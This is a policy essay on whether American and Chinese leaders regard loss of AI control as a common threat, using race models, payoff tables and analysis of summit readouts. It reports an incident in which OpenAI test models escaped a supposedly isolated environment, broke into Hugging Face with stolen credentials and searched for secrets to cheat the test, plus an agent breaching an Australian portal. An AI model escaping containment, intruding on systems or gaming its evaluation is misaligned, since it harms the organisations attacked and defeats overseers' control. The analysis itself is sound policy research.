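# Whether US and Chinese leaders see loss of AI control as a shared threat

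## Loss of control, misuse, and how to recognise a leader's belief

The United States and China are the world's two leading AI powers, and both governments treat AI as an area of strategic competition. Some of AI's dangers set the two countries against each other. A better American cyberweapon, for example, leaves China worse off, and vice versa. Other dangers might hurt both countries. The usual example is loss of control, roughly the prospect that the people who run AI systems can no longer control them. Whether American and Chinese leaders see this as a shared danger is an open question, and the chances of cooperation between them depend a good deal on the answer.

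A government that fears its rival has reason to build AI faster, but two governments that fear the same thing have reason to slow down together, pool what they know about safety or agree on limits, provided each trusts the other to keep the bargain. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper about racing to build AI far beyond human ability, argues that the US and China face a trust dilemma: mutual restraint would suit both better than a race, but they lack a common understanding of the danger. A Chinese state-media commentary, Global Times' *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'*, points to the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow could negotiate over arms because both wanted to avoid annihilation despite their hostility. If leaders instead think that only the loser of an AI race is in danger, they will see holding back as losing the race.

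After a summit in September 2026 between the US president, Donald Trump, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, and to open a direct line for reporting serious AI incidents. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state-media outlet Sputnik, quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying in November that the dialogue should help with "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". Those words could reflect a fear of losing control of AI, but they could also reflect concern about hackers or a war that starts by mistake.

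### Five dangers

"Loss of control" has a strict sense and several looser ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses the term only for scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The report is part of a series of scientific surveys that governments started at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. It lists China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated members of its advisory panel. The panel gave only technical feedback, so China's nomination is very weak evidence of what Chinese leaders think.

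Such a scenario would require three things: systems able to undermine human control, a tendency in those systems to use that ability, and people who deploy them with enough access to do harm. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that existing systems showed early signs of the ability but were well short of the level needed. Some experts think it implausible that the rest will ever follow, while others think human extinction is a possible outcome.

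Other definitions set a lower threshold. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, includes one by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, based on whether the operator can still prevent unintended outcomes or return the system to a safe state. A policy practitioner told the study's researchers that the term is still "poorly defined", and under the study's own interpretation even a chatbot that gets round a guardrail technically qualifies. An intermediate definition is the most useful for interpreting what politicians say. Under this definition, AI systems act outside the direction of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot readily stop or correct them.

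An event of July 2026 fits that middle sense. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, in an environment its staff believed had no internet access. The models got out and used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability to break into Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts AI models and data. In OpenAI's account, relayed in The Korea Times' *What to know about AI hacking blamed on rogue OpenAI models* (2026), they went to "extreme lengths" to find secret information that would help them cheat on the test. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events in the attackers' log. According to the Reuters reporting in The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, an independent researcher found traces of OpenAI's agents testing the site as early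 as 13 May, and OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders made them public. The case falls short of the strict definition because control was not impossible to regain. Hugging Face removed the intruders and rebuilt its machines.

Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It is one cause of loss of control, but on its own it can be harmless. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which was always in the same place during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to a place rather than to fetch the coin, and the researchers could not have detected this from its behaviour during training.

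Misuse is harm that people cause by using AI as they intend to. AI companies' own security analyses indicate that state-associated groups already use AI tools in cyber operations. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) discusses a graver possibility, which is still hypothetical. Some analysts worry that AI could locate an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, and so remove its nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence. Whether this use of AI counts as misuse is disputable, since a government hunting enemy submarines with AI would call it defence.

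Non-state groups misuse AI too. Criminals use it for scams, fraud and blackmail, but governments worry more that it could help such groups make a weapon. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models before release because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

Escalation by accident is a crisis or war that grows out of an event neither government intended. It fits badly into the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accident. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) points out that this division leaves out structural risks, which arise from the situation the players are in. In *US, China plan AI incident channel*, a report by the American state broadcaster VOA, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, gives the example of an AI system accidentally carrying out a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.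 The affected country would have to decide quickly, with poor information, whether this was an act of war.

### Rival and common threats

A rival threat is one where harm to one country benefits or protects the other. A common threat harms both countries whoever caused it, so neither gains from the other's loss. The diplomats who negotiated over nuclear weapons dealt mainly with rival threats. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* observes that AI poses both kinds, combining threats between states with threats from non-state groups and misaligned systems.

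Misuse by states is a rival threat almost by definition. Misuse by terrorists is mostly a shared one, since an epidemic that starts in one country can reach the other. A commentary from CISS, the security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes misuse by non-state actors as the clearest opening for early cooperation between China and the United States. But a criminal gang can live in one country and rob only the other, and the host government may not mind.

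Loss of control in the strict sense looks like a common threat, because a system that obeys nobody does not obey the country that built it either. The full argument takes more steps and has weak points, which the next section covers. Loss of control in the looser senses is not necessarily a common threat. A runaway program that wrecks only its developer's own network is a nuisance for one country and may be welcome to its competitor. Whether misalignment is a shared threat depends on who it affects. A faulty American chatbot, for example, may be a commercial opening for a Chinese one.

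Accidental escalation is a difficult case because both countries would lose the war, but each may gain from risking it. A government that seems willing to let a crisis get out of control can win concessions from one that is not. Leaders can therefore sincerely dread such a war and still refuse to back down.

People also hold both kinds of fear at once. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI systems as three threats to national security. Evidence that an official worries about runaway AI doesn't show how he ranks it against the threat from a rival state.

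Some cases involve both misuse and loss of control. Suppose Chinese spies steal an American model, run it without its developer's monitoring, and then lose control of it. The theft is an act of rivalry, but the loss of control may be a problem for everyone. An American official who fears this sequence may talk about loss of control sincerely, yet he is likely to conclude that the United States needs more secure laboratories and a longer lead over China, and he need not consider joint restraint. A case can also count as loss of control when it begins with a human decision. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, includes the possibility that people lose control of highly agentic systems because somebody released them on purpose.

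Or suppose that an agent from one country breaks into systems in the other. This has already happened between allies. VOA reports that Australia found an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Such an event is a loss of control, since nobody ordered it, but it harms one country and leaves the other to apologise. The confusion that follows might endanger both countries. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, sensibly divides AI incidents into accidents in research and deliberate attacks, but the victim may not know which has occurred. When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, it did not know which model had attacked it, and it learned of OpenAI's part only the following week. The two companies then worked together. A ministry in Beijing that traced such an attack to an American laboratory would have less reason to accept that it was a test gone wrong. Paul Triolo,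 a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, considers this kind of event a likely trigger for the new incident channel. A government might therefore want the channel because it fears being misunderstood, even if it does not fear that machines will escape human control for good.

### What leaders say, believe and do

Outsiders cannot observe a leader's beliefs and must infer them from speeches and acts, which can mislead. A leader may speak of a danger that does not trouble him because doing so is polite, or because it helps him bargain, since a country that is behind in a race gains if everyone slows down. He may also keep quiet about something he fears because admitting it would look weak at home. A government may act for reasons other than the belief its actions suggest. For example, a licensing rule that delays new chatbots could come from worry about runaway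 systems or from a wish to police what chatbots tell citizens.

Cheap talk is a statement that costs the speaker nothing and that he would make whether or not he believed it. A costly signal is an act that a government would be unlikely to take unless it held the belief in question. The difference between them is one of probabilities. Evidence should change an observer's mind according to how much likelier it is to come from a believer than from a non-believer:

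odds of belief after = odds before × P(evidence if the leader believes) ÷ P(evidence if he does not)

Some invented figures show the size of the effect. Suppose a leader who fears loss of control would call for safe AI with a probability of 0.95, and one who does not would do so with a probability of 0.90. An observer who started at even odds that the leader had this fear should move only to about 51 per cent after hearing the call. Suppose also that a leader with the fear would halt a national AI project over the risk of losing control with a probability of 0.20, and one without it would do so with a probability of 0.02. Starting again from even odds, the observer should move to about 91 per cent after seeing a halt. If no halt comes, the figure should drop only to about 45 per cent, because most leaders with the fear would not have halted a project either. Sceptics who treat the absence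 of a great sacrifice as proof of disbelief are therefore overstating weak evidence.

The official summaries of the September summit commit the two governments to little. The Chinese readout (a government's own account of a meeting, which may differ from the other side's) includes the line that "AI must be kept under human control" and a promise to prevent AI's "misuse and abuse", as quoted in War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). According to the same analysis, the arrangements come with no enforcement or verification and would not restrain AI development in either country. The words are therefore weak evidence of what the leaders believe, though they may be sincere. A working incident channel would be stronger evidence. Triolo thinks each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and a government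 that then told its chief rival about its own failures would be giving something up.

### Four questions for every piece of evidence

These distinctions come down to four questions, which can be put to a speech, a treaty text or a regulation alike.

1. Does the speaker mean AI acting on its own, or people using it?
2. Does the speaker say that the harm reaches both countries, whoever built the system?
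3. Does the speaker deny that winning the race protects the winner?
4. Has the government accepted a cost because of the belief?

Even when people are discussing the same event, it can be hard to tell whether they mean a danger from the AI or from its users. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, said that no AI had gone rogue in the Hugging Face attack, because people had decided to switch off safeguards and the system had followed its prompt. Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University thought that the AI had done it "all by itself, as far as we can tell". Officials sometimes distinguish the two. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* summarises a spring 2026 profile of Bessent, which described an effort inside the administration to monitor risks from "runaway systems to catastrophic misuse". The Chinese term *shikong*, usually translated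 as "loss of control", is similarly ambiguous, which matters for reading Xi's speeches.

The harm has to reach both countries because a leader can believe in runaway AI but see it as the other side's problem, caused by the other side's carelessness. The Global Times commentary comes close to the evidence needed. It discusses AI agents that take unauthorised actions and argues that the risk exists whichever country's company released the model. But it is a newspaper's opinion, not a leader's, and its main purpose is to argue against American restrictions on Chinese technology.

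The question about the race identifies a position that the others miss. A person can think that AI might escape and that everybody would suffer, and still want to race because he thinks it safest for a careful country to get there first. Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" leaves little room for a danger that would harm the winner too. The speaker's country also matters. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States is ahead and that China is close enough to think it can catch up. A Chinese official who says that nobody can win this race is therefore asking the country in the lead to slow down, which would suit China whatever he believed, so the same words from an American official would be better evidence of belief.

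A leader's sacrifice need not be as dramatic as halting a project. Sharing safety research with a rival is also a sacrifice, because, as *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) explains, work on safety can also improve a system's capabilities, and joint work on cyber risks may mean telling the rival about one's own infrastructure. The leader must also make the sacrifice because of the belief. American controls on chip exports to China cost American companies sales, but a government could impose them purely to stay ahead.

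A hypothetical minister in either capital might tell a conference that "AI must stay safe and controllable." He has not said what might escape control, or whose control it might escape. He could mean a chatbot that offends the censors, a drone that a hacker takes over, or a company that has grown too big for its regulator. He has named no harm and no country that would suffer it. His statement is compatible with racing, since a minister who wants his country to win can promise that its AI will be safe and controllable and hint that the rival's will not. Making it also did not require his government to give anything up. He passes none of the four questions, but he may still be badly frightened of runaway AI.

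A second minister might say, "A system that escapes its developers would endanger us and our rival alike, whichever of us built it, and building it first would not save us." She is talking about AI acting on its own, she says it endangers both countries, and she denies that building it first protects anyone. But her statement doesn't show that her government would give anything up because of this belief. To judge that, an outsider would need to see the government do something, such as stop a training run or let foreign inspectors into a laboratory, and would need some reason to think it acted out of this fear and not because it had run short of chips.

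## Why loss of control could threaten both countries alike

People who hope that Washington and Beijing will cooperate on AI often go straight from the thought that a runaway system would obey neither of them to the conclusion that both governments have reason to hold back. The conclusion needs several more claims, and any one of them could be false while the rest are true:

1. An uncontrolled AI system would harm both countries, whichever of them built it.
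2. A lead in the race does not protect the country that has it.
3. Leaders in both capitals believe this.
4. Each side knows that the other believes it.
5. The fear outweighs the prize for winning.

### Harm to the builder and to the rival

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calls the damage from an uncontrolled superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability in almost every field) a "public cost", because the developer and its rival both suffer it. According to Rendall and colleagues, a state that controlled a superintelligence could put itself at the head of a hierarchy of states, but a superintelligence that escaped might take that position itself.

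Loss of control could threaten both countries even if it harmed one more than the other. The threat is shared as long as the developer's rival would lose more from the disaster than it would gain from seeing its competitor hurt. A runaway system would start on its developer's computers and might ruin those first, so a rival government whose banks and power stations are harder to reach might expect to suffer much less and accept the damage. But somebody would have to stop the system at the border, and in the strict sense of loss of control nobody can. A superintelligence could also copy itself to computers elsewhere.

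That reply works only for the extreme case. The OpenAI agents of 2026 broke into particular organisations, and most countries lost nothing. So the argument is about AI that nobody has built yet, and a leader who doubts that anybody will build it need not accept the argument.

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Many people accept the danger and still want to race. In September 2026 Sarah Heck, head of public policy at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, told a forum that the United States had to stay ahead. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* quotes her as saying, "You cannot do safety from second place." On one reading she is plainly right, since a country that is behind cannot test systems it doesn't have, and others have little reason to copy its rules. On a more ambitious reading, a country that is a year ahead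 can spend six months on testing and still finish first.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of AI races. Several teams compete, each with some capability *c*, and each chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI then works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own safe AI at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's safe AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

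Suppose that every team can see the others' capabilities and that the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's level. Overtaking is then worth about *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team has nothing to gain from overtaking when these are equal, which happens at

*s* = Δ / *e*

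That is the most safety the leader can choose without falling behind, up to the maximum of 1. With full enmity and a lead of 0.3, the winner's AI is safe 30 per cent of the time, and a lead of 0.6 raises this to 60 per cent. So a lead does increase safety in this model, which supports Heck's point. But halving the enmity *e* to 0.5 while keeping the lead at 0.3 raises the figure just as much as doubling the lead.

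In one respect, the model makes the race argument look stronger than it is. It assigns teams their capabilities at random, so they don't have to do anything to gain a lead. A government has to move fast to gain one, which leaves less time for testing. The race argument also requires the lead to last. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage would make any advantage short-lived, and the Los Angeles Times reports that American officials have found evidence of Chinese-linked attempts to steal or replicate the best American models.

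The leading country also has to use its lead to be careful rather than to get further ahead. OpenAI was among the leading companies in July 2026, and by the newspaper's account it did not know that its agents had broken out of a test until their victim told it. Being ahead only meant that it met this failure early. A large lead held by a careful country is probably safer than a close race, but that gives the country behind no reason to accept second place.

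### What each government thinks the other thinks

Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes its warning about "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which appears alongside intentional misuse in the same sentence. Signing required very little of either government, and the US administration that signed has since left office.

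Roussel and colleagues list more evidence that governments' fear is growing, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the AI safety institutes that several countries founded. Hardly any of this evidence comes from China, and the executive order is no longer in force.

Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, grants that the Chinese Communist Party would dislike an uncontrollable AI that undermined its rule. But he told the Los Angeles Times that it would be "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing sees an international problem with a negotiated solution, especially while it believes it is behind. The Party can use licences and inspections to deal with the danger at home, but its inspectors have no power over American laboratories. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the same newspaper that China is watching American runaway incidents "very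 closely". If so, Beijing has at least noticed that some of the danger lies outside its jurisdiction, although it could respond by trying to catch up.

Even if both governments sincerely fear losing control of AI, they may not believe each other. An American official may see Chinese talk of restraint as a tactic of the country that is behind. In September 2026, China's foreign ministry responded to the American debate on AI safety by accusing Washington of "fearmongering". Each side could instead watch what the other builds, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, and that measurements of its abilities are often far off. Senior American officials doubt that anyone could verify or enforce an agreement, the Los Angeles Times reports. Without verification, neither government could easily tell whether the other had stopped its work or hidden it.

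### Weighing the fear against the prize

A small game with invented numbers helps explain the remaining claim. Two leaders each choose whether to race or hold back. A country that races alone gets 10 and its rival gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 6. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each gets 5 on average.

The game now includes a catastrophe in which each country loses 20 and neither collects a prize. Its probability is 20 per cent if one country races and 30 per cent if both do. A lone racer therefore expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. The last column shows the same game for a leader who puts the two probabilities at 5 and 10 per cent.

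| This leader | The rival | No catastrophe | Risks of 20% and 30% | Risks of 5% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Races | Holds back | 10 | 4 | 8.5 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | −4 | −1 |
| Races | Races | 5 | −2.5 | 2.5 |

Without the catastrophe, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so the two leaders end up with 5 each when they could have had 6. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With the catastrophe, holding back is better if the rival holds back (6 against 4), but racing is still better if the rival races (−2.5 against −4). *The Manhattan Trap* calls this a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather cooperate but should defect if the other does. The shared danger therefore makes mutual restraint possible but still risky, and with these numbers a leader should hold back only if he thinks the rival will do so with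 a probability above about 43 per cent.

A leader who trusts his rival completely to hold back will also race if he puts the risk of losing control in a lone race below about 13 per cent. At a risk *p*, his expected payoff from racing alone is 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 10 − 30*p*, which exceeds the payoff of 6 from mutual restraint when *p* is below that level.

Suppose one leader puts the risk of losing control at 20 per cent if one country races and 30 per cent if both do, while the other puts it at 5 and 10 per cent. The less worried leader does better by racing whatever the other does, getting 8.5 rather than 6 if the other holds back and 2.5 rather than −1 if the other races. The worried leader knows this and races too, because he expects −2.5 from racing and −4 from holding back. He ends up with an expected loss instead of the certain 6 he would get if both held back, and he can't prevent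 this alone. There is no good reason to expect the two leaders to settle on the same estimate, since experts within each country disagree about whether the danger exists.

Fear can also lead a leader to race. Suppose he thinks that his rival racing alone would carry a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, but that racing alone himself would carry only 10 per cent, because his engineers are more careful. Racing alone is now worth 7 to him, so he prefers it to mutual restraint, which is worth 6. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls this extra motive a "saviour premium" and shows that it grows with the size of the catastrophe. The people most afraid of AI may therefore be the most eager to build it first, which seems to me to be what gives Heck's remark its force. If both governments reason this way, at least one of them is wrong to think its own race would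 be safer.

Whether a state races depends as much on how bad it thinks a loss of control would be as on how likely it thinks one is. *The Manhattan Trap* gives the example of a state that is 90 per cent confident it can control a superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of a loss of control that threatens human survival. In the game above, that state would race, because 10 per cent is below the threshold. If it valued the catastrophe at worse than −30, it would hold back, and at −200 a risk of 2 per cent would be enough to stop it racing. A leader can also come to favour restraint without becoming more afraid, by expecting less from victory. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner of a race would gain a decisive advantage over the losers. If the payoff to a lone racer is 8 instead of 10, the threshold falls from 13 per cent to about 7.

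### Races under uncertainty

Later models differ on how much the prospect of a shared catastrophe deters racing. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon for the American research organisation RAND, examines the choice before a race begins. According to Tan's summary, it finds that safe development can be a stable outcome when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also published by RAND, likewise finds that accumulating risks from misuse, misalignment and proliferation could create conditions for cooperation.

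Tan looks at a race already under way and reaches a much bleaker result. One country deploys a powerful AI and the other follows. The AI is worth *V*, it is safe with probability π, the follower gets a share *S* of its value, a catastrophe costs each country *D*, and the leader has paid *I* to build it. The two payoffs are

leader: (1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: *S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

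A country rushes to deploy when leading has a higher payoff than following. The catastrophe term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out, and the country deploys once *V* exceeds *I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π), however large *D* is. A greater catastrophe only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", where countries deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. Under nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a country that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason to wait.

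The algebra is correct, but it assumes that the rival will deploy anyway, at the same moment and with the same risk. In the worked game, the rival's racing alone creates a 20 per cent risk, and the leader's racing raises it to 30. If the leader's racing raised it to more than 36 per cent, he would do better to stop even while his rival went on. In Tan's model, the two countries also cannot make an agreement while they race. And it is debatable whether the US and China are in such a race. Rendall and colleagues think that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". Tan proposes making whoever deploys unsafe AI liable for the damage, or sharing the prize. As the follower's share approaches half, the threshold for rushing to deploy goes to infinity, because nobody gains by being first.

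In a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues add uncertainty about whether anyone can build a superintelligence at all. In their model, each country either pauses or races, and a country that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15 per cent of the time, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race with little technical uncertainty, a mutual pause is stable once the catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Pausing while the rival races makes sense only when the catastrophe is nearly 9 times as bad. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither side can be confident that racing would succeed.

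The most troubling case has a clear leader. Suppose the leader would win 90 per cent of the time if both countries behaved alike. It prefers to pause, whatever its rival does, once the catastrophe is about as bad as winning is good. The country behind keeps racing unless the catastrophe is at least about 3.7 times as bad, because the leader's pause is its best chance to overtake. If the leader pauses and its rival races, the formulas give a catastrophe about 5 per cent of the time, against 15 per cent if both race, because the careless country finishes first only a third of the time. But only an unusually calm government would pause while its rival caught up. Roussel and colleagues also assume that both countries agree on how bad the catastrophe would be, and leave differing beliefs to future work. Given the effect of differing beliefs in the worked game, this omission favours their conclusion.

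Armstrong and colleagues found that a race can become more dangerous when teams know one another's capabilities. For two fully hostile teams, with capability about as important as risk-taking, their formulas give a disaster in half of all races when the teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, and in two thirds when they know everyone's. The risk rises because a team that sees a rival close behind cuts corners on safety. This result weakens the case that more openness would make the US and China more cautious. However, the teams in the model cannot sign agreements, and openness is most useful to governments that can.

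### When only the loser suffers

The danger of misuse by a rival state reverses this logic. Suppose AI never escapes control, but the winner can use it against the loser, whose payoff falls from 0 to −20. A lone racer still gets 10, and mutual restraint still gives 6 each. If both race, each has an even chance of 10 or −20, which averages −5. A side that holds back while its rival races gets −20. Racing against a racing rival is therefore better than holding back by 15 points, up from 5 without the danger. The greater the danger, the stronger the case for racing, keeping one's best models secret, guarding them against theft and denying the other side the chips to build its own. A leader with this fear may sound just as alarmed about AI as one who fears runaway systems. States have reached agreements about such dangers, as with nuclear weapons, but in that case each side could destroy the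 other, so both were in danger.

Terrorists who used AI to start an epidemic could hurt both countries, but neither has to give up the race to prevent this. Each can keep building more capable models while making sure that they refuse to help with a pathogen. Leaders also don't have to believe anything speculative to take the threat seriously, because governments feared biological terrorism long before AI. An agreement on terrorists may well come sooner than one on loss of control, but it would be a modest achievement because it would leave the race unchanged. It would also carry a risk, because testing whether a model can help make biological weapons involves secrets that neither government wants the other to learn.

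### Where rivals could work together

Two 2025 studies go beyond models to examine where the two countries' concerns overlap and what the countries could safely do about those concerns. Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum was a lead author of both, so the studies are not fully independent.

For *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues collected 44 policy and company documents in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. Researchers fluent in both languages read them in the original and sorted 430 passages by the kind of risk or rule they discussed. Two authors then separately judged whether the overlap on each topic was strong, moderate or weak, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The study left out international declarations to focus on what each country tells its own people, which makes it a useful check on diplomatic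 language.

Siddiqui and colleagues found strong overlap between Chinese and American concerns about systems that are unreliable or give users too little information about how they work. Overlap was moderate on bias, cybersecurity and dangerous capabilities, and weak only on privacy. Among dangerous capabilities, overlap was quite strong on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the emphasis differed. A Chinese state-linked institute listed hazardous chemicals as a type of forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography, while American documents focused on how much a model would help somebody build a weapon. A Chinese draft standard mentioned AI-made chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference. The researchers found only "some evidence" of Chinese concern about AI that acts autonomously, copies itself or evades human control, and far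 more discussion of it in the United States.

In the spring of 2024, loss of control, the danger on which the argument for cooperation depends, was mainly an American concern, at least on paper. That finding is now dated, because the American sample relied heavily on Biden's executive order, which his successor rescinded, and because Chan says that loss of control has since appeared more often in Chinese speeches and documents. Overlapping concerns also don't always amount to a common threat, since both governments can dislike unreliable chatbots without either being harmed by the other's.

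*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, rates four kinds of research by the risks of cooperating on them. Joint work might advance dangerous AI in general, help the rival more than oneself, reveal secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in shared software. The ratings rest on argument and historical example, without experiments, and the study does not try to measure the benefits. The study finds cooperation easier on verification, meaning methods for checking a claim about an AI system or the computers that run it, and on shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident. It finds shared infrastructure and joint testing of models harder, because computers can serve many purposes and some tests need secret knowledge. Joint testing of the systems that monitor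 and restrain AI, which matter most for loss of control, seemed less risky than joint testing of the models themselves.

Cold War history offers some encouragement. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked, and an accidental Soviet launch would have endangered the United States too. A method that reliably stopped AI systems from copying themselves without permission might be worth sharing for similar reasons, if doing so gave away nothing else.

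In the worked game, a worried leader should hold back once he thinks his rival is reasonably likely to do the same. Inspection could give him grounds to think so, but Bucknall and colleagues say the techniques for checking how much computing power a country has used are still at an early stage. They also warn that a rival who helped design the checks could build in a way to cheat them.

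## The 2024 Biden–Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima during a summit of Pacific economies and endorsed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Biden had about two months left in office, and Donald Trump had already been elected to succeed him. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that day that the United States and China had never made this statement before (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting*, The American Presidency Project, 2024). In an essay that the Indian newspaper Mint carried in January 2026, Sullivan called it the two presidents' first substantive joint statement on the national-security risks of AI.

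The agreement is good evidence that the two governments can settle something about AI while they compete over it, but much weaker evidence that either leader fears losing control of AI. It mainly concerns a danger that would arise only if a government chose to let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

### Three accounts of one meeting

The presidents issued no joint document. The White House published *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two accounts. The main one, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), is timestamped 08:28 on 17 November. A spokesperson added more detail at 12:04 in *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

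| Subject | White House readout | Main Chinese readout | Chinese spokesperson's overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks of AI | "address the risks of AI systems, improve AI safety" | nothing | "deal with risks of AI systems, make AI safer" |
| Nuclear weapons | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | the same words | the same words |
| Military AI in general | "develop AI technology in the military field in a prudent and responsible manner" | nothing | "adopt a prudent and responsible attitude when developing AI for the military domain" |

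The nuclear line is the only one on AI that all three accounts share word for word, which suggests that officials had settled it in advance. The line on military AI commits neither country to much. It assumes that both will keep developing AI for their armed forces and leaves each to decide what is prudent.

The main Chinese readout has no sentence on the risks of AI, and its list of areas of progress since the previous summit has "AI" where the White House has "artificial intelligence-related risks". Han Mo and Yang Yijun's Chinese-language report for Xinhua, the state news agency, has the same gaps. A Chinese newspaper reader would have learned that humans should decide on nuclear use, but not that the presidents thought AI systems had risks to deal with. Beijing did not disown the point about AI risks, which its spokesperson published under the ministry's name a few hours later, but it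 chose to give the nuclear sentence more prominence. The Xinhua report uses *kongzhi*, an ordinary Chinese verb for control, in the nuclear sentence, and does not use *shikong*, the usual term for loss of control.

One line of Xi's remarks in the main readout fits the idea of a common threat. He listed AI beside climate change as a global challenge that needs American and Chinese cooperation, but he did not say what harm he had in mind.

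### From Bletchley to Lima

A year earlier, both governments had agreed to a text that does raise problems of control. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists unintended problems of control alongside intentional misuse. It attributes these problems partly to people's incomplete understanding of what the most capable models can do. It also calls many AI risks "inherently international in nature" and states that unintended harm could be "catastrophic".

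Taken at face value, those lines of the Bletchley Declaration contain much of the argument that loss of control threatens everyone. But 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the declaration, and a text that had to suit Israel, Kenya, China and the United States is weak evidence of what any one of them thinks. It lets each country classify risks according to "national circumstances", and it singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology but doesn't mention armed forces. The Biden–Xi statement in Lima, by contrast, made a specific military commitment and didn't mention AI systems escaping control.

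About two weeks after Bletchley, Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that their officials should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The first such talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North American department, co-chaired. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) lists American officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, and Chinese officials from the regulators and ministries responsible for science, planning, industry and the internet. Neither government listed its defence ministry among the participants.

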